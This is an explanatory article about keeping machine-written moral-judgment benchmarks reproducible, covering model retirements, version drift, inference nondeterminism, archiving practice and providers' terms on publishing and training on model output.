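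How soon a generator is withdrawn after publication depends partly on how old it was when the paper came out. The GPT-4o snapshot in the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark was 15 months old by then. But newer models can also be withdrawn quickly. For a test of persuasion, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025) had o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 write 600 moral dilemmas and used 60 of them. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 seven months after the paper appeared. OpenAI's retirement date for o4-mini came after 11 months, and GPT-5 is due to follow after 13. Using three models made the dilemmas less dependent on one model's habits, but losing any of the three would prevent a full rerun.

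Official shutdown dates are not completely reliable. The October 2026 shutdowns probably happened on time, since OpenAI scheduled them in April 2026 and had removed those models from its list of upcoming shutdowns by mid-November. But in April 2025, a user of OpenAI's community forum asked why gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 still worked seven months after its listed shutdown. Dates also vary by platform. OpenAI listed 13 September 2024 for that snapshot, while Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* gave 27 January 2025 for the same version on Azure. An auditor should record the platform along with the date, and send a test request if possible.

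Providers also give little notice by academic standards. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, but gave only three months' notice that its remaining GPT-4o snapshots would end on 14 October 2026. Peer review can easily take longer than that, so a generating model may be available when a team submits its paper but withdrawn by the time readers first see the paper.

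### An unstated version is a different failure

If OpenAI restored all its old models, researchers could rerun the GPT-4o steps of the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark, because the paper names the snapshot. To regenerate the clear-cut half of MoralChoice, they would still have to choose between at least two versions of GPT-4. For Value-Informed Actions, they would not know which company's models to try.

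If a paper doesn't state which version of a model it used, the version is harder to identify after the model is withdrawn. While both versions of GPT-4 were running, a researcher could have given each the MoralChoice prompt and compared the results with the published scenarios. The comparison would have provided some evidence of which version was used, though it might not have been conclusive. Now the researcher needs the MoralChoice builders' request logs to identify the version.

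An audit should record in separate columns whether the generator's exact version is known and whether that version is available, because authors can always state which version they used but can't prevent its withdrawal.

### How an alias changes before withdrawal

The name "gpt-4" has referred to more than one model. The original version was gpt-4-0314, from March 2023. OpenAI released gpt-4-0613 that June, and its 2026 list shows "gpt-4" pointing to the later version. The same research script could therefore have called different models at different times.

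Some aliases are meant to point to different model snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update on 24 November 2026 to "chat-latest", which follows the model in ChatGPT, and states that its underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". If a benchmark paper names only "chat-latest" as its generator and gives no date, readers have almost no way to identify the model.

Starting on 13 November 2024, Microsoft moved deployments that customers had set to update automatically from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the January 2024 version. This was about ten weeks before it retired the older version, so someone checking only the retirement date would think these deployments still used the March 2023 version in December.

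Providers can also replace a model when they shut it down. ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) reported that OpenAI would automatically replace older models such as davinci with newer ones in January 2024. Requests to a retired Claude model instead fail with an error. An error is much better for research, because a silent replacement could leave one dataset with two generators and no record of where the change occurred.

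MoralChoice warns that the API models it tested might change during the survey, and it records when its queries were sent. A timestamp can identify which version a model alias pointed to, provided someone also knows when the alias switched versions.

### How much models change between versions

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave identical questions to the same two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. On a set of opinion-survey questions, which are closer to value evaluation, the March version answered 97.6% and the June version 22.1%. A team that used "gpt-4" to label opinions that summer could have received mostly answers or mostly refusals, depending on when it ran the model.

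In *Replication for Language Models*, a political science study, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated the same annotation tasks over many months with language models and with crowdworkers. The models could be accurate, but their performance often varied more between runs than the researchers considered acceptable. In many cases, the researchers couldn't rerun earlier work at all.

Studies of moral judgment also treat versions as different models. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) tested the December 2022 and July 2023 versions of ChatGPT separately. It set the temperature to 0 and asked about each dilemma in 48 ways, combining eight orders of the 12 ethical considerations with all six orders of the three possible decisions. Comparing versions requires this kind of control, because a model's preference for the first option could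 otherwise look like a change in its moral views.

In DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had very similar value preferences, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3. Models from different companies differed more. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose actions that favoured truthfulness, while Mixtral tended to neglect it. This suggests that a successor from the same family is the safer substitute for a withdrawn model. However, these preferences are averages over many dilemmas, and two models with the same average can disagree about individual cases.

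The Value-Informed Actions results show how large that hidden disagreement can be. For each model, Shen and colleagues break down the mismatches between stated values and chosen actions out of 7,392 cases.

| Model | Agrees with the value, chooses the opposing action | Disagrees with the value, chooses the supporting action | All mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |
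| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |

GPT-4o had 958 fewer mismatches of the second kind than its predecessor, so the two models must have behaved differently in at least 13% of all cases, even though their totals differ by only five percentage points. The true figure could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these counts.

The 13% comes from these models answering test questions, not labelling a benchmark, so it doesn't estimate how many labels would change. Still, it means that similar overall results are poor evidence that one model can replace another.

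### What a few changed labels do to a score

Suppose GPT-4o labelled 1,000 dilemmas like Dana's as "wrong" or "not wrong". A tested model matches 800 of those labels, for a score of 80%. After GPT-4o is withdrawn, the builders relabel everything with a successor, which gives 80 of the dilemmas (8%) the opposite label.

Because there are only two possible labels, flipping one turns a match into a mismatch or vice versa. The new score depends on which dilemmas have their labels flipped.

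| Flipped labels the tested model had matched | Matches lost | Matches gained | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 80 | 0 | 72% |
| 64 of 80 | 64 | 16 | 75.2% |
| 40 of 80 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| None | 0 | 80 | 88% |

If *s* is the old score, *f* the share of labels that flip, and *m* the share of those flipped labels that the tested model had matched, the new score is:

*s* + *f*(1 − 2*m*)

If the flips are unrelated to the tested model's answers, the model will have matched about 80% of the old labels that flipped, and its score will fall to about 75%. But flips are more likely on difficult dilemmas, where the model may have matched only half of the old labels. Its score would then stay at 80% even though 80 labels had changed, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the labels are the same.

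Rankings are just as vulnerable. A second model that scored 78% could end up anywhere from 70% to 86%. In the worst case, the first model falls to 72% while the second rises to 86%, although neither model's answers have changed. A tested model from the same family as the successor is especially likely to gain, since the two may make similar judgments.

Anyone can measure the 8% after withdrawal if the builders published the old labels. Only repeated runs saved before withdrawal can show how many labels the old model would have changed on a second run. When Shen and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on a subset of their data at a low temperature, responses varied by less than 5%. If GPT-4o's moral labels were about that unstable, random variation could account for a good part of the 8%.

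### Should researchers use closed models at all?

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling recommend that researchers use open models and store a fixed version locally, so that other people can repeat a study without a company's permission. Companies withdraw models for their own reasons. Anthropic says it does so to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies".

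Defenders of closed models can reply that published data remain usable, as MoralChoice's continued use shows. Nobody can regenerate a human-written benchmark either. The crowdworkers who wrote ETHICS have dispersed, and a new group would write different scenarios. But researchers still use the dataset because they can read its items and check its labels.

Losing the generating model matters less when people supplied the labels than when the model did. People can still check a sample of the machine-made labels, but they can no longer test how much those labels depended on the prompt. Shen and colleagues compared eight prompts before they generated their dataset. If a benchmark's developers tried only one prompt before the model was withdrawn, readers can't find out whether another would have produced different labels.

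The other common defence is that the strongest models may produce better labels. Sorensen and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because, in their early trials, it listed a wider range of values than the average annotator. People checked a tenth of the dataset, and all three reviewers approved 91% of those entries. When asked to add missing values, reviewers suggested some only 0.35% of the time. The approval rate is fairly convincing, but the low rate of suggestions is less so because paid reviewers have little reason to search hard for omissions.

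By late 2025, however, closed models had only a small advantage on at least one related task. *MoReBench* compared candidate graders with human experts and found that the best open-weight model came within 1.2 points of GPT-5's F1 score. Another open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result may not carry over to moral labels, because a judgment that an answer meets an expert's criterion is easier to check than a judgment that an action is wrong. Still, builders should test an open model before assuming they need a closed one.

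The case against using closed models is therefore strongest for machine-made labels that people haven't checked. For items with human labels, a closed generator is a more reasonable choice if the builders name its version and publish its output. If a later, stronger model improves the labels, the result should count as a new version of the benchmark, because its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

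### What providers have promised

Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the parameters that determine a model's behaviour) long term. It says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model about its retirement, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

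Anthropic could in principle regenerate a withdrawn model's output by running the preserved weights again, but preserving them doesn't give outsiders a way to do so. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights also doesn't cover any of the panel's identified generators, which all came from OpenAI or Meta. It would cover the Claude model that helped write the 600 dilemmas for the persuasion test.

OpenAI's deprecation page contains no comparable commitment to preserve weights. It says developers may "in some cases" be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown and directs them to the sales team, but it doesn't list prices or eligible models. A well-funded laboratory might be able to regenerate a dataset this way, but a reviewer or a graduate student probably couldn't.

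Users have started looking for substitutes for withdrawn models. One asked on OpenAI's community forum for archived outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Old outputs can show how a model tended to write, but not how it would have answered a new prompt.

Restoring access to a model might not reproduce the original conditions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* notes that the version of Google's text-bison-001 available through the API had extra processing steps after the model. The same weights could give different answers without those steps. Settings can also disappear. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. Earlier versions of the API also reject any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. A reader who copied the exact model name, prompts and settings from a paper that used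 one of those models might therefore get only an error message, even if the model was available.

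## Releasing a machine-written benchmark that others can rebuild

Builders can't stop a provider from withdrawing a model, but they can save good records while it still runs. These records allow two kinds of rebuild. A replay applies the recorded filters and edits to the saved raw generations, while a rerun calls the generator again. A replay should reproduce the published benchmark exactly, even after the model is gone, but a rerun often won't.

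### The procedure, in order

1. Fix the generator before it writes the first item. With a hosted model, call a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13 instead of an alias. With a downloaded model, keep a copy of the weights and publish a hash of every file, because modified copies often circulate under nearly the same name.
2. Log every call, including errors and retries, and save the whole response as well as the request. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API, the response includes the model used, the time and the service tier that handled the request, which can differ from the one requested. Builders can also attach an item's identifier to each call, which makes it easy to match the log to the dataset.
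3. Save the full prompt and all settings. The prompt should be the exact text that the model received, with every example filled in, rather than a template.
4. Keep every raw generation, including the rejected ones.
5. Record the filters and human edits. Publish each filter's code, threshold and rule for breaking ties, and keep the text from before and after each edit. If a model did the filtering, save its answers too, since a second run might reject different items.
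6. Archive everything under a permanent identifier such as a DOI, which continues to work if the files move. Harvard Dataverse and Zenodo both issue them.
7. Test the rebuild on a clean machine, using only the archive. Ideally, someone outside the team does this and compares the hash of the rebuilt file with the published one.

There is good evidence for the last two steps. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) surveyed machine-learning papers and followed links to 6,098 GitHub repositories. Of these, 460 had disappeared, were empty or contained only documentation. Of the 5,638 with code, 1,778 (32%) had no file listing the software the code needs.

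Even published code often fails on another computer. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and had released their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

A replay on a clean machine can be checked for an exact match, but a rerun needs a looser test, such as comparing the share of generated dilemmas that the filter keeps. If the filter originally kept 60% and the rerun keeps 58%, the process is probably intact. If the rerun keeps 30%, the archive is probably missing a setting or part of the prompt.

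### A filter that others can repeat

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) documented a filter unusually well in *Judging by the Cover*. They applied it to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions that pairs a true answer with a false one. Without seeing the question, a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time using only six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer.

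Namjoo and colleagues' filter removes the pair that most reinforces this pattern, recalculates, and repeats until the classifier's AUC falls to a chosen threshold. AUC measures how well the classifier separates the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filter then puts back any pair that doesn't raise the AUC above the threshold. If several pairs tie for removal, it removes the one with the smallest identifier. They also give the numerical tolerance for comparing AUC with the threshold. With these details, anyone who has the original 790 pairs should be able to recover the 476 that the filter kept.

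HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers, has a larger flaw. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so the classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 with the same six features. The HaluBench benchmark copied 10,000 of these items with their labels, so it has the same flaw. In MedHallu, where a model wrote the false medical answers, the AUC was 0.821.

A moral benchmark with model-written good and bad arguments could have the same problem. If the builders kept the rejected arguments, a later user could check whether the generator wrote longer bad arguments or the filter kept the long ones.

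### Why a seed is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws.

Suppose a model is writing about what Dana forgot to water, and gives "plants" a probability of 0.62 and "garden" 0.38. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "plants" if the number is below 0.62, and "garden" otherwise. The seed produces 0.6199, so the model writes "plants". On the next run, a tiny difference in the calculation lowers the probability of "plants" to 0.6198. The seed produces 0.6199 again, but the model now writes "garden", and the rest of the story may change with it.

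Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software always takes the most probable token. But if two tokens are almost tied, the same tiny difference can reverse their order.

The differences come from rounding. Computers usually handle numbers with fractional parts using floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

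When a model answered identical requests differently, many programmers, including Willison (2025) in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, had blamed the unpredictable order in which parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work. In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues gave a different main explanation on *Connectionism*, the research blog of their company, Thinking Machines. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. Because the number of users varies, an identical request can produce different text at busy and quiet times.

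A seed therefore controls only the sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that removing the numerical differences requires software that calculates each request the same way whatever else is in the batch.

### How much the output varies

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs in an experiment by Thinking Machines. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that all 1,000 outputs matched when the experiment used software whose results don't depend on how requests are batched.

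Later studies changed one condition at a time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a popular program for running language models. The model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Larger batches do not always have a larger effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batch conditions at temperature zero. The output changed at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

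Number formats make a much bigger difference. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran small open models at temperature zero in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs within one format were identical, but between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats. For one model, 19% of mathematics answers switched between right and wrong. Most of the differences came from near-ties between tokens. In one set of 59 prompts whose outputs differed, the top two tokens had exactly equal BF16 scores in 30. An open-weight model's name and weights are therefore not enough for an exact rerun, because different servers may run it in different formats.

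The choice of inference engine can matter even more. Pape and colleagues ran five models on six engines with the same weights, prompts and hardware. In the worst case, a model scored 78.5% on mathematics problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama. Hidden defaults explained much of this gap. Ollama penalised repeated words, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even when the researchers requested the raw prompt. Someone who copied a paper's prompt and temperature could miss both defaults. A repetition penalty would probably also change the style of a machine-written dilemma, since it acts directly on word choice.

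These studies mostly used mathematics, science and coding questions, so their percentages don't carry over to moral items. But longer texts should be harder to repeat than short labels. If each token has a small, independent chance *p* of changing, the chance that a text of *n* tokens stays the same is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 0.1%, a one-token label stays the same 99.9% of the time, a 300-token dilemma 74% and a 1,000-token dilemma 37%. In practice, changes cluster at near-ties, where the most likely tokens have similar probabilities, rather than occurring at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical noise significantly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and has almost no effect on those close to 0 or 1. A story is likely to contain many near-ties, because a model can choose among several plausible names, jobs and settings.

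### Getting an exact rerun

Builders who run an open-weight model themselves can remove most of this variation. SGLang and vLLM, another popular engine, have modes in which the batch doesn't affect the result, so the same seed gives the same output. In a test from *CoRun* (2026), at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed, each of 32 prompts gave the same output alone as in a batch of 32, for all three models tested. Each output had at most eight tokens, far shorter than a dilemma, but Xin and colleagues also exactly reproduced seeded reinforcement learning runs with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

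Repeatable output takes longer to generate. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Even a tenfold delay is tolerable for a team that generates its benchmark once, because a one-hour job would still finish overnight. The delay matters more to a company with millions of users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which a single request for repeatable output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%.

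An exact rerun still depends on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found serious reproducibility problems from rounding alone. Builders should therefore record the inference engine and its version, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs. They should also keep the raw generations, even when the weights are public, because nobody may have a working GPU of that type in ten years.

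### What hosted services promise about seeds

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all decline to guarantee identical output. OpenAI promises a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but it now marks the seed as deprecated, which usually means a company plans to remove the feature. It has also deprecated the system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes in its servers. An older OpenAI guide, *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, warned that such changes might happen a few times a year. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* points out that OpenAI's newer Responses API has no seed setting.

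Google also offers only a best effort at reproducible output, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Microsoft is more candid about its Azure service, saying in its *reproducible output* guide that it is "not uncommon" for responses to vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer responses generally vary more.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic offers no seed parameter, and it relied on temperature zero to make Claude's output deterministic. Anthropic warns that results won't be fully deterministic even at that setting.

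Some newer models no longer allow users to set the temperature. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. A builder could request temperature zero, receive no error, and honestly report a setting that had no effect. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports on his website that future Gemini models will reject such requests, which would prevent this mistake. Until then, builders should check the model's documentation on the day they generate the data and save a copy with the log.

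### Choosing a generator

The choice of generator determines what others can repeat. Besides closed and open-weight models, builders can use fully open models, which come with their training data. One example is OLMoE, which Du and colleagues tested.

| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from saved generations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact rerun | Not guaranteed | Possible with the same software and hardware | Possible with the same software and hardware |
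| Rerun with a changed prompt | Until withdrawal | At any time | At any time |
| Search the training data for copied dilemmas | No | Usually not | Yes |

The last row matters for moral benchmarks because many of them draw on the same few sources. If a generator trained on Scruples, for example, some of its "new" dilemmas may be close copies of Reddit posts. With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data for the originals.

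An open-weight model served by someone else loses some of these advantages. Routing services pass each request to one of several providers, which may run the model differently. Pape and colleagues advise researchers to record the provider for every request and to describe the results as time-dependent if they can't keep the route constant.

There is little direct evidence on how much quality a builder loses by using an open model to write dilemmas, but evidence from related tasks suggests the loss may be small. Open-weight models did nearly as well as the leading closed models at grading answers for MoReBench and, in Zhu and Lazar's comparison, at writing its rubrics, though the rubric measure may reward long lists. Fully open models are a riskier choice because neither comparison provides much evidence about them.

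The prompt may matter more than the model. When Shen and colleagues tested eight prompts for Value-Informed Actions, experts accepted more than twice as many outputs from the best prompt as from the worst. A team can compare two or three models in the same way, using judges who don't know which model wrote each output. With 80 outputs per model and acceptance rates around 90%, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance. If the open model trails by less than that, its greater repeatability is a good reason to choose it.

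### What it takes to keep everything

Storage is seldom a good reason to discard raw generations. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, a token is about four characters of English, so ten thousand items of 1,000 tokens each take up about 40 megabytes at one byte per character.

Saving rejected items adds little to the total. GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas for DailyDilemmas, and at 1,000 tokens each they would take up 200 megabytes. Saving a 2,000-token prompt with each of 10,000 calls would add 80 megabytes. Token probabilities take up more space, but storing them is still practical. OpenAI's API can return up to 20 likely alternatives for each token, though not every model may support this. For 10 million tokens, that would be 200 million entries, which take up about 4 gigabytes at 20 bytes each. These entries show where the top alternatives were almost equally likely, which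 is where a rerun is most likely to differ.

The dataset hosts that NeurIPS recommends allow much more data than this. Kaggle and OpenML accept up to 200 gigabytes per dataset, Hugging Face 300 gigabytes for public datasets, and Harvard Dataverse a terabyte.

A better reason to hold back some generations is their content. A model may have repeated private text or written something harmful, so someone has to read the rejected items before publication. Builders also need to check that the provider's terms allow publication of the output. If they remove an item for either reason, they should keep its identifier and the reason in the log so the counts still add up.

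### Tools that keep the log

DataDreamer, an open-source Python library from 2024, is one tool for this work. A builder writes the generation process as a series of steps, and the library saves each result. If the job stops halfway, it can resume from the saved results instead of calling the model again. Other people can also use the saved steps as a starting point for replaying the process.

Before relying on any such tool, a team should check when it was last released and whether it works with the chosen model. Software in this field is often short-lived. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues catalogued in January 2026, 44 (22%) had gone six months without a change to their main code. If only one logging library can read a benchmark's records, they may become unreadable when that library stops working.

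The safest format is a plain text file with one record per call, which a short script can write without a library. Teams that use DataDreamer can export their records to the same format and archive them with the exact version of DataDreamer they used. Storage on the provider's servers is no substitute, since the provider decides how long to keep the records.

### Releasing the records without giving away the test

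The main objection to full release is contamination, and raw generations add to the risk because even the rejected dilemmas resemble the real ones.

Builders can hold back part of the test, as MoReBench planned to do with half of its scenarios. They should divide the items at random so that the two halves are similarly difficult. A model that has trained on the public half should then do better on it than on the private half. Suppose a model scores 85% on 500 public items and 78% on 500 private ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about five points, so this seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though a three-point gap could be.

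The private half of a benchmark is less private if a hosted model wrote it, because the model's provider processed every item. Testing a hosted model on the private half also sends the items to that model's provider. Builders who want to keep the items secret should generate them with an open-weight model on their own computers and limit how often they test hosted models on them.

Another option is to delay part of the release. The team can publish its code, prompts and half of the items immediately, then release the other half and all the raw generations on a fixed date or when it replaces the benchmark. Until then, outsiders can't check the unreleased items for mistakes, so the team could show them to a few independent auditors who agree not to share them.

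A team can make a delayed release more trustworthy by publishing a hash of the complete private archive with the paper. When the archive comes out two years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed a label or removed an awkward item. The hash should cover the whole archive rather than individual labels, because if a label can only be "wrong" or "not wrong", anyone can discover it by hashing both and seeing which one matches.

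A hash proves that the files haven't changed since the team published the hash, but not that the log is complete or that the named model wrote the items. If the generator is open-weight and the team recorded its setup, an auditor can check whether that model wrote the items by rerunning a random sample of calls.

Releasing the full recipe can also help against contamination. Anyone with the prompts and an open-weight generator can generate new dilemmas after a model has finished training and have people label them. The model's developer can't have trained on those exact items, though it could have used the same recipe to produce similar ones.

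## What model providers' terms allow authors to release

Before publishing benchmark text that a model wrote, a team has to check the contract it accepted with its account if the model is hosted, or the licence that comes with the weights if the model was downloaded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't claim to own what their models write, and they generally let customers publish it. The harder problem arises when someone outside the team later downloads the benchmark and trains a model on it.

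### The terms in late 2026

Providers usually have one contract for consumers and another for API customers, and most benchmark builders need the API contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the ordinary ChatGPT service, ban automatic extraction of output, so a script that collects dilemmas from the ChatGPT website breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have a similar ban on automated access.

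OpenAI's API contract, the Services Agreement, first took effect on 31 May 2025, according to the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026. It dates Anthropic's API contract to 17 June 2025 and Anthropic's usage policy, which customers must also follow, to 12 November 2026. Google changed its Gemini API terms on 27 August 2026, but the change only added an advertisement for a new model, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* (2026).

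The table adds two open-weight families: Llama, from Meta, which wrote part of UniMoral, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Terms and date | Who owns outputs | Publishing them | Training competing models on them | Presenting them as human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 1 January 2026 | Customer | Allowed | Banned, with an exception for private classifiers | Not allowed |
| Anthropic API, 17 June 2025, with usage policy of 12 November 2026 | Customer | Allowed | Banned, and training any model needs permission | Not allowed without attribution |
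| Google Gemini API, 27 August 2026 | Google claims no ownership | Allowed, except for some preview models on Google Cloud | Banned | Not allowed if meant to deceive |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, 23 July and 6 December 2024 | Meta claims no ownership | Allowed | Allowed, but a released model's name must begin with "Llama" | Not allowed |
| Qwen3, April 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence of January 2004 | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |

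The exception to free publication is Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which bar a Google Cloud customer from disclosing a preview model's output to a third party without Google's written permission. Publishing a benchmark that contains such output is disclosure. Google exempts many models by name, and an earlier version of the list included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Benchmark builders who use a preview model should check the list on the day they generate the output and save a copy.

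The bans on training also differ in scope. OpenAI's 2025 API agreement bars customers from using output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", but doesn't define "compete". It lets customers train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute those models. Anthropic's contract also bans training competing models, and its *Usage Policy* requires permission to train any AI model on outputs.

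This difference could affect a benchmark like the Artificial Moral Assistants one, whose builders trained a small grading model on human scores of GPT-4o's reasoning. OpenAI's exception covers such a grader if the team keeps it private. A team that trained one on scores of Claude's reasoning would need Anthropic's permission, even though a model that grades moral arguments hardly competes with Claude.

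Open-weight licences can also set conditions on training other models with a model's output. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences banned using outputs to improve other language models, and Meta replaced that ban with the naming rule in Llama 3.1. Alibaba's own licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires a notice such as "Built with Qwen" on models trained on its output, while the Qwen3 models have no such condition. Because terms can differ within a model family, a builder needs to check the licence of the exact model.

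### Saying that a model wrote it

OpenAI's consumer terms ban presenting output as human-generated. For writers who use the API, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* requires disclosure of AI's role "in a way that no reader could possibly miss". OpenAI wrote that rule with books and short stories in mind. In a separate passage on research, OpenAI welcomes publications and sets no disclosure standard, so it is unclear whether a benchmark has to meet the rule for writers. Several of the panel's papers would not meet it, because their abstracts don't name the generating model.

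Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned "presenting results as human-generated". The current policy no longer includes that line, but it bans submitting AI-assisted work without proper attribution, which would cover a benchmark paper that credited people with scenarios a model wrote. Google's policy, as ConductAtlas summarises it, bars users from deceiving others by presenting AI-generated content as solely human-created.

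*MoReBench* puts some model-generated scenarios under the heading "Expert Written", and a heading like that is risky under rules like these. The paper prints its prompts, but a later dataset that copied only the heading would mislead readers about who wrote the text.

### Does the restriction follow the data?

Suppose a team uses OpenAI's API to write a benchmark.

1. The team accepts OpenAI's agreement. It owns the dilemmas, as far as anyone can, and promises not to use them to develop a competing model.
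2. It publishes the dilemmas as a test. It hasn't trained anything, so it has kept its promise.
3. A company with no OpenAI account downloads the benchmark and trains a chatbot on it. The company has promised OpenAI nothing, so OpenAI has no contract to enforce against it.
4. OpenAI could sue for copying only if the dilemmas were under copyright and OpenAI held that copyright. But it has assigned any rights it had to the team.

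Model output may not be protected by copyright in the United States. The legal commentary site Terms.Law cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026. The case concerned an image that its owner said a machine had made by itself, so the ruling doesn't settle how much prompting or editing would make a person the author.

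OpenAI's agreement also obliges customers not to "permit End Users" to do what customers may not do themselves. On a plain reading, a team doesn't break this clause by publishing a benchmark that someone else trains on. OpenAI defines an end user as someone who uses the customer's account or an application connected to OpenAI's API, and downloading a text file involves neither.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are riskier for authors, because they forbid customers to "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model. Authors might break this rule by publishing dilemmas in a file called "train" with instructions for fine-tuning a chatbot, but probably not by publishing the same dilemmas as a test and asking people not to train on them.

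The company in the third step may also have its own account, as many AI developers do. OpenAI defines output as only the responses to a customer's own inputs and excludes responses generated for other users. A company that trains on another team's benchmark therefore seems to fall outside OpenAI's ban even if it is a customer. Anthropic's usage policy applies to anyone who uses its products and refers simply to "outputs", so it could cover a researcher who uses Claude to write code and separately trains a classifier on a benchmark that Claude wrote for someone else. It is unclear whether Anthropic intended this.

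### Are the restrictions a mirage?

Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many of these restrictions may be unenforceable even against customers. They start from copyright law, where a licence normally permits some of the copying that the owner could otherwise forbid. If neither model weights nor outputs qualify for copyright, the provider has nothing to license.

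The provider's remaining claim is under its contract, which is a matter of state law. US federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Lemley and Henderson think this rule probably covers machine-written text, even though copyright doesn't protect it. Facts have no human author either, yet the rule covers them when they appear in a written work, and courts have applied it to an uncopyrightable database. On this view, a provider can't use a contract to recreate the control that Congress decided not to give it. Lemley and Henderson acknowledge that no court had directly decided the question for machine-written text.

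They also think weak enforcement is partly good, because broad bans discourage honest research and limit competition. But it leaves providers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses. They would prefer that legislators define those uses.

A contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a disc of telephone listings, even though nobody can hold copyright in a telephone number. The buyer had accepted the licence and then sold access to the listings online. A customer who agrees not to train a rival model on OpenAI's output, and then trains one on it, is in much the same position.

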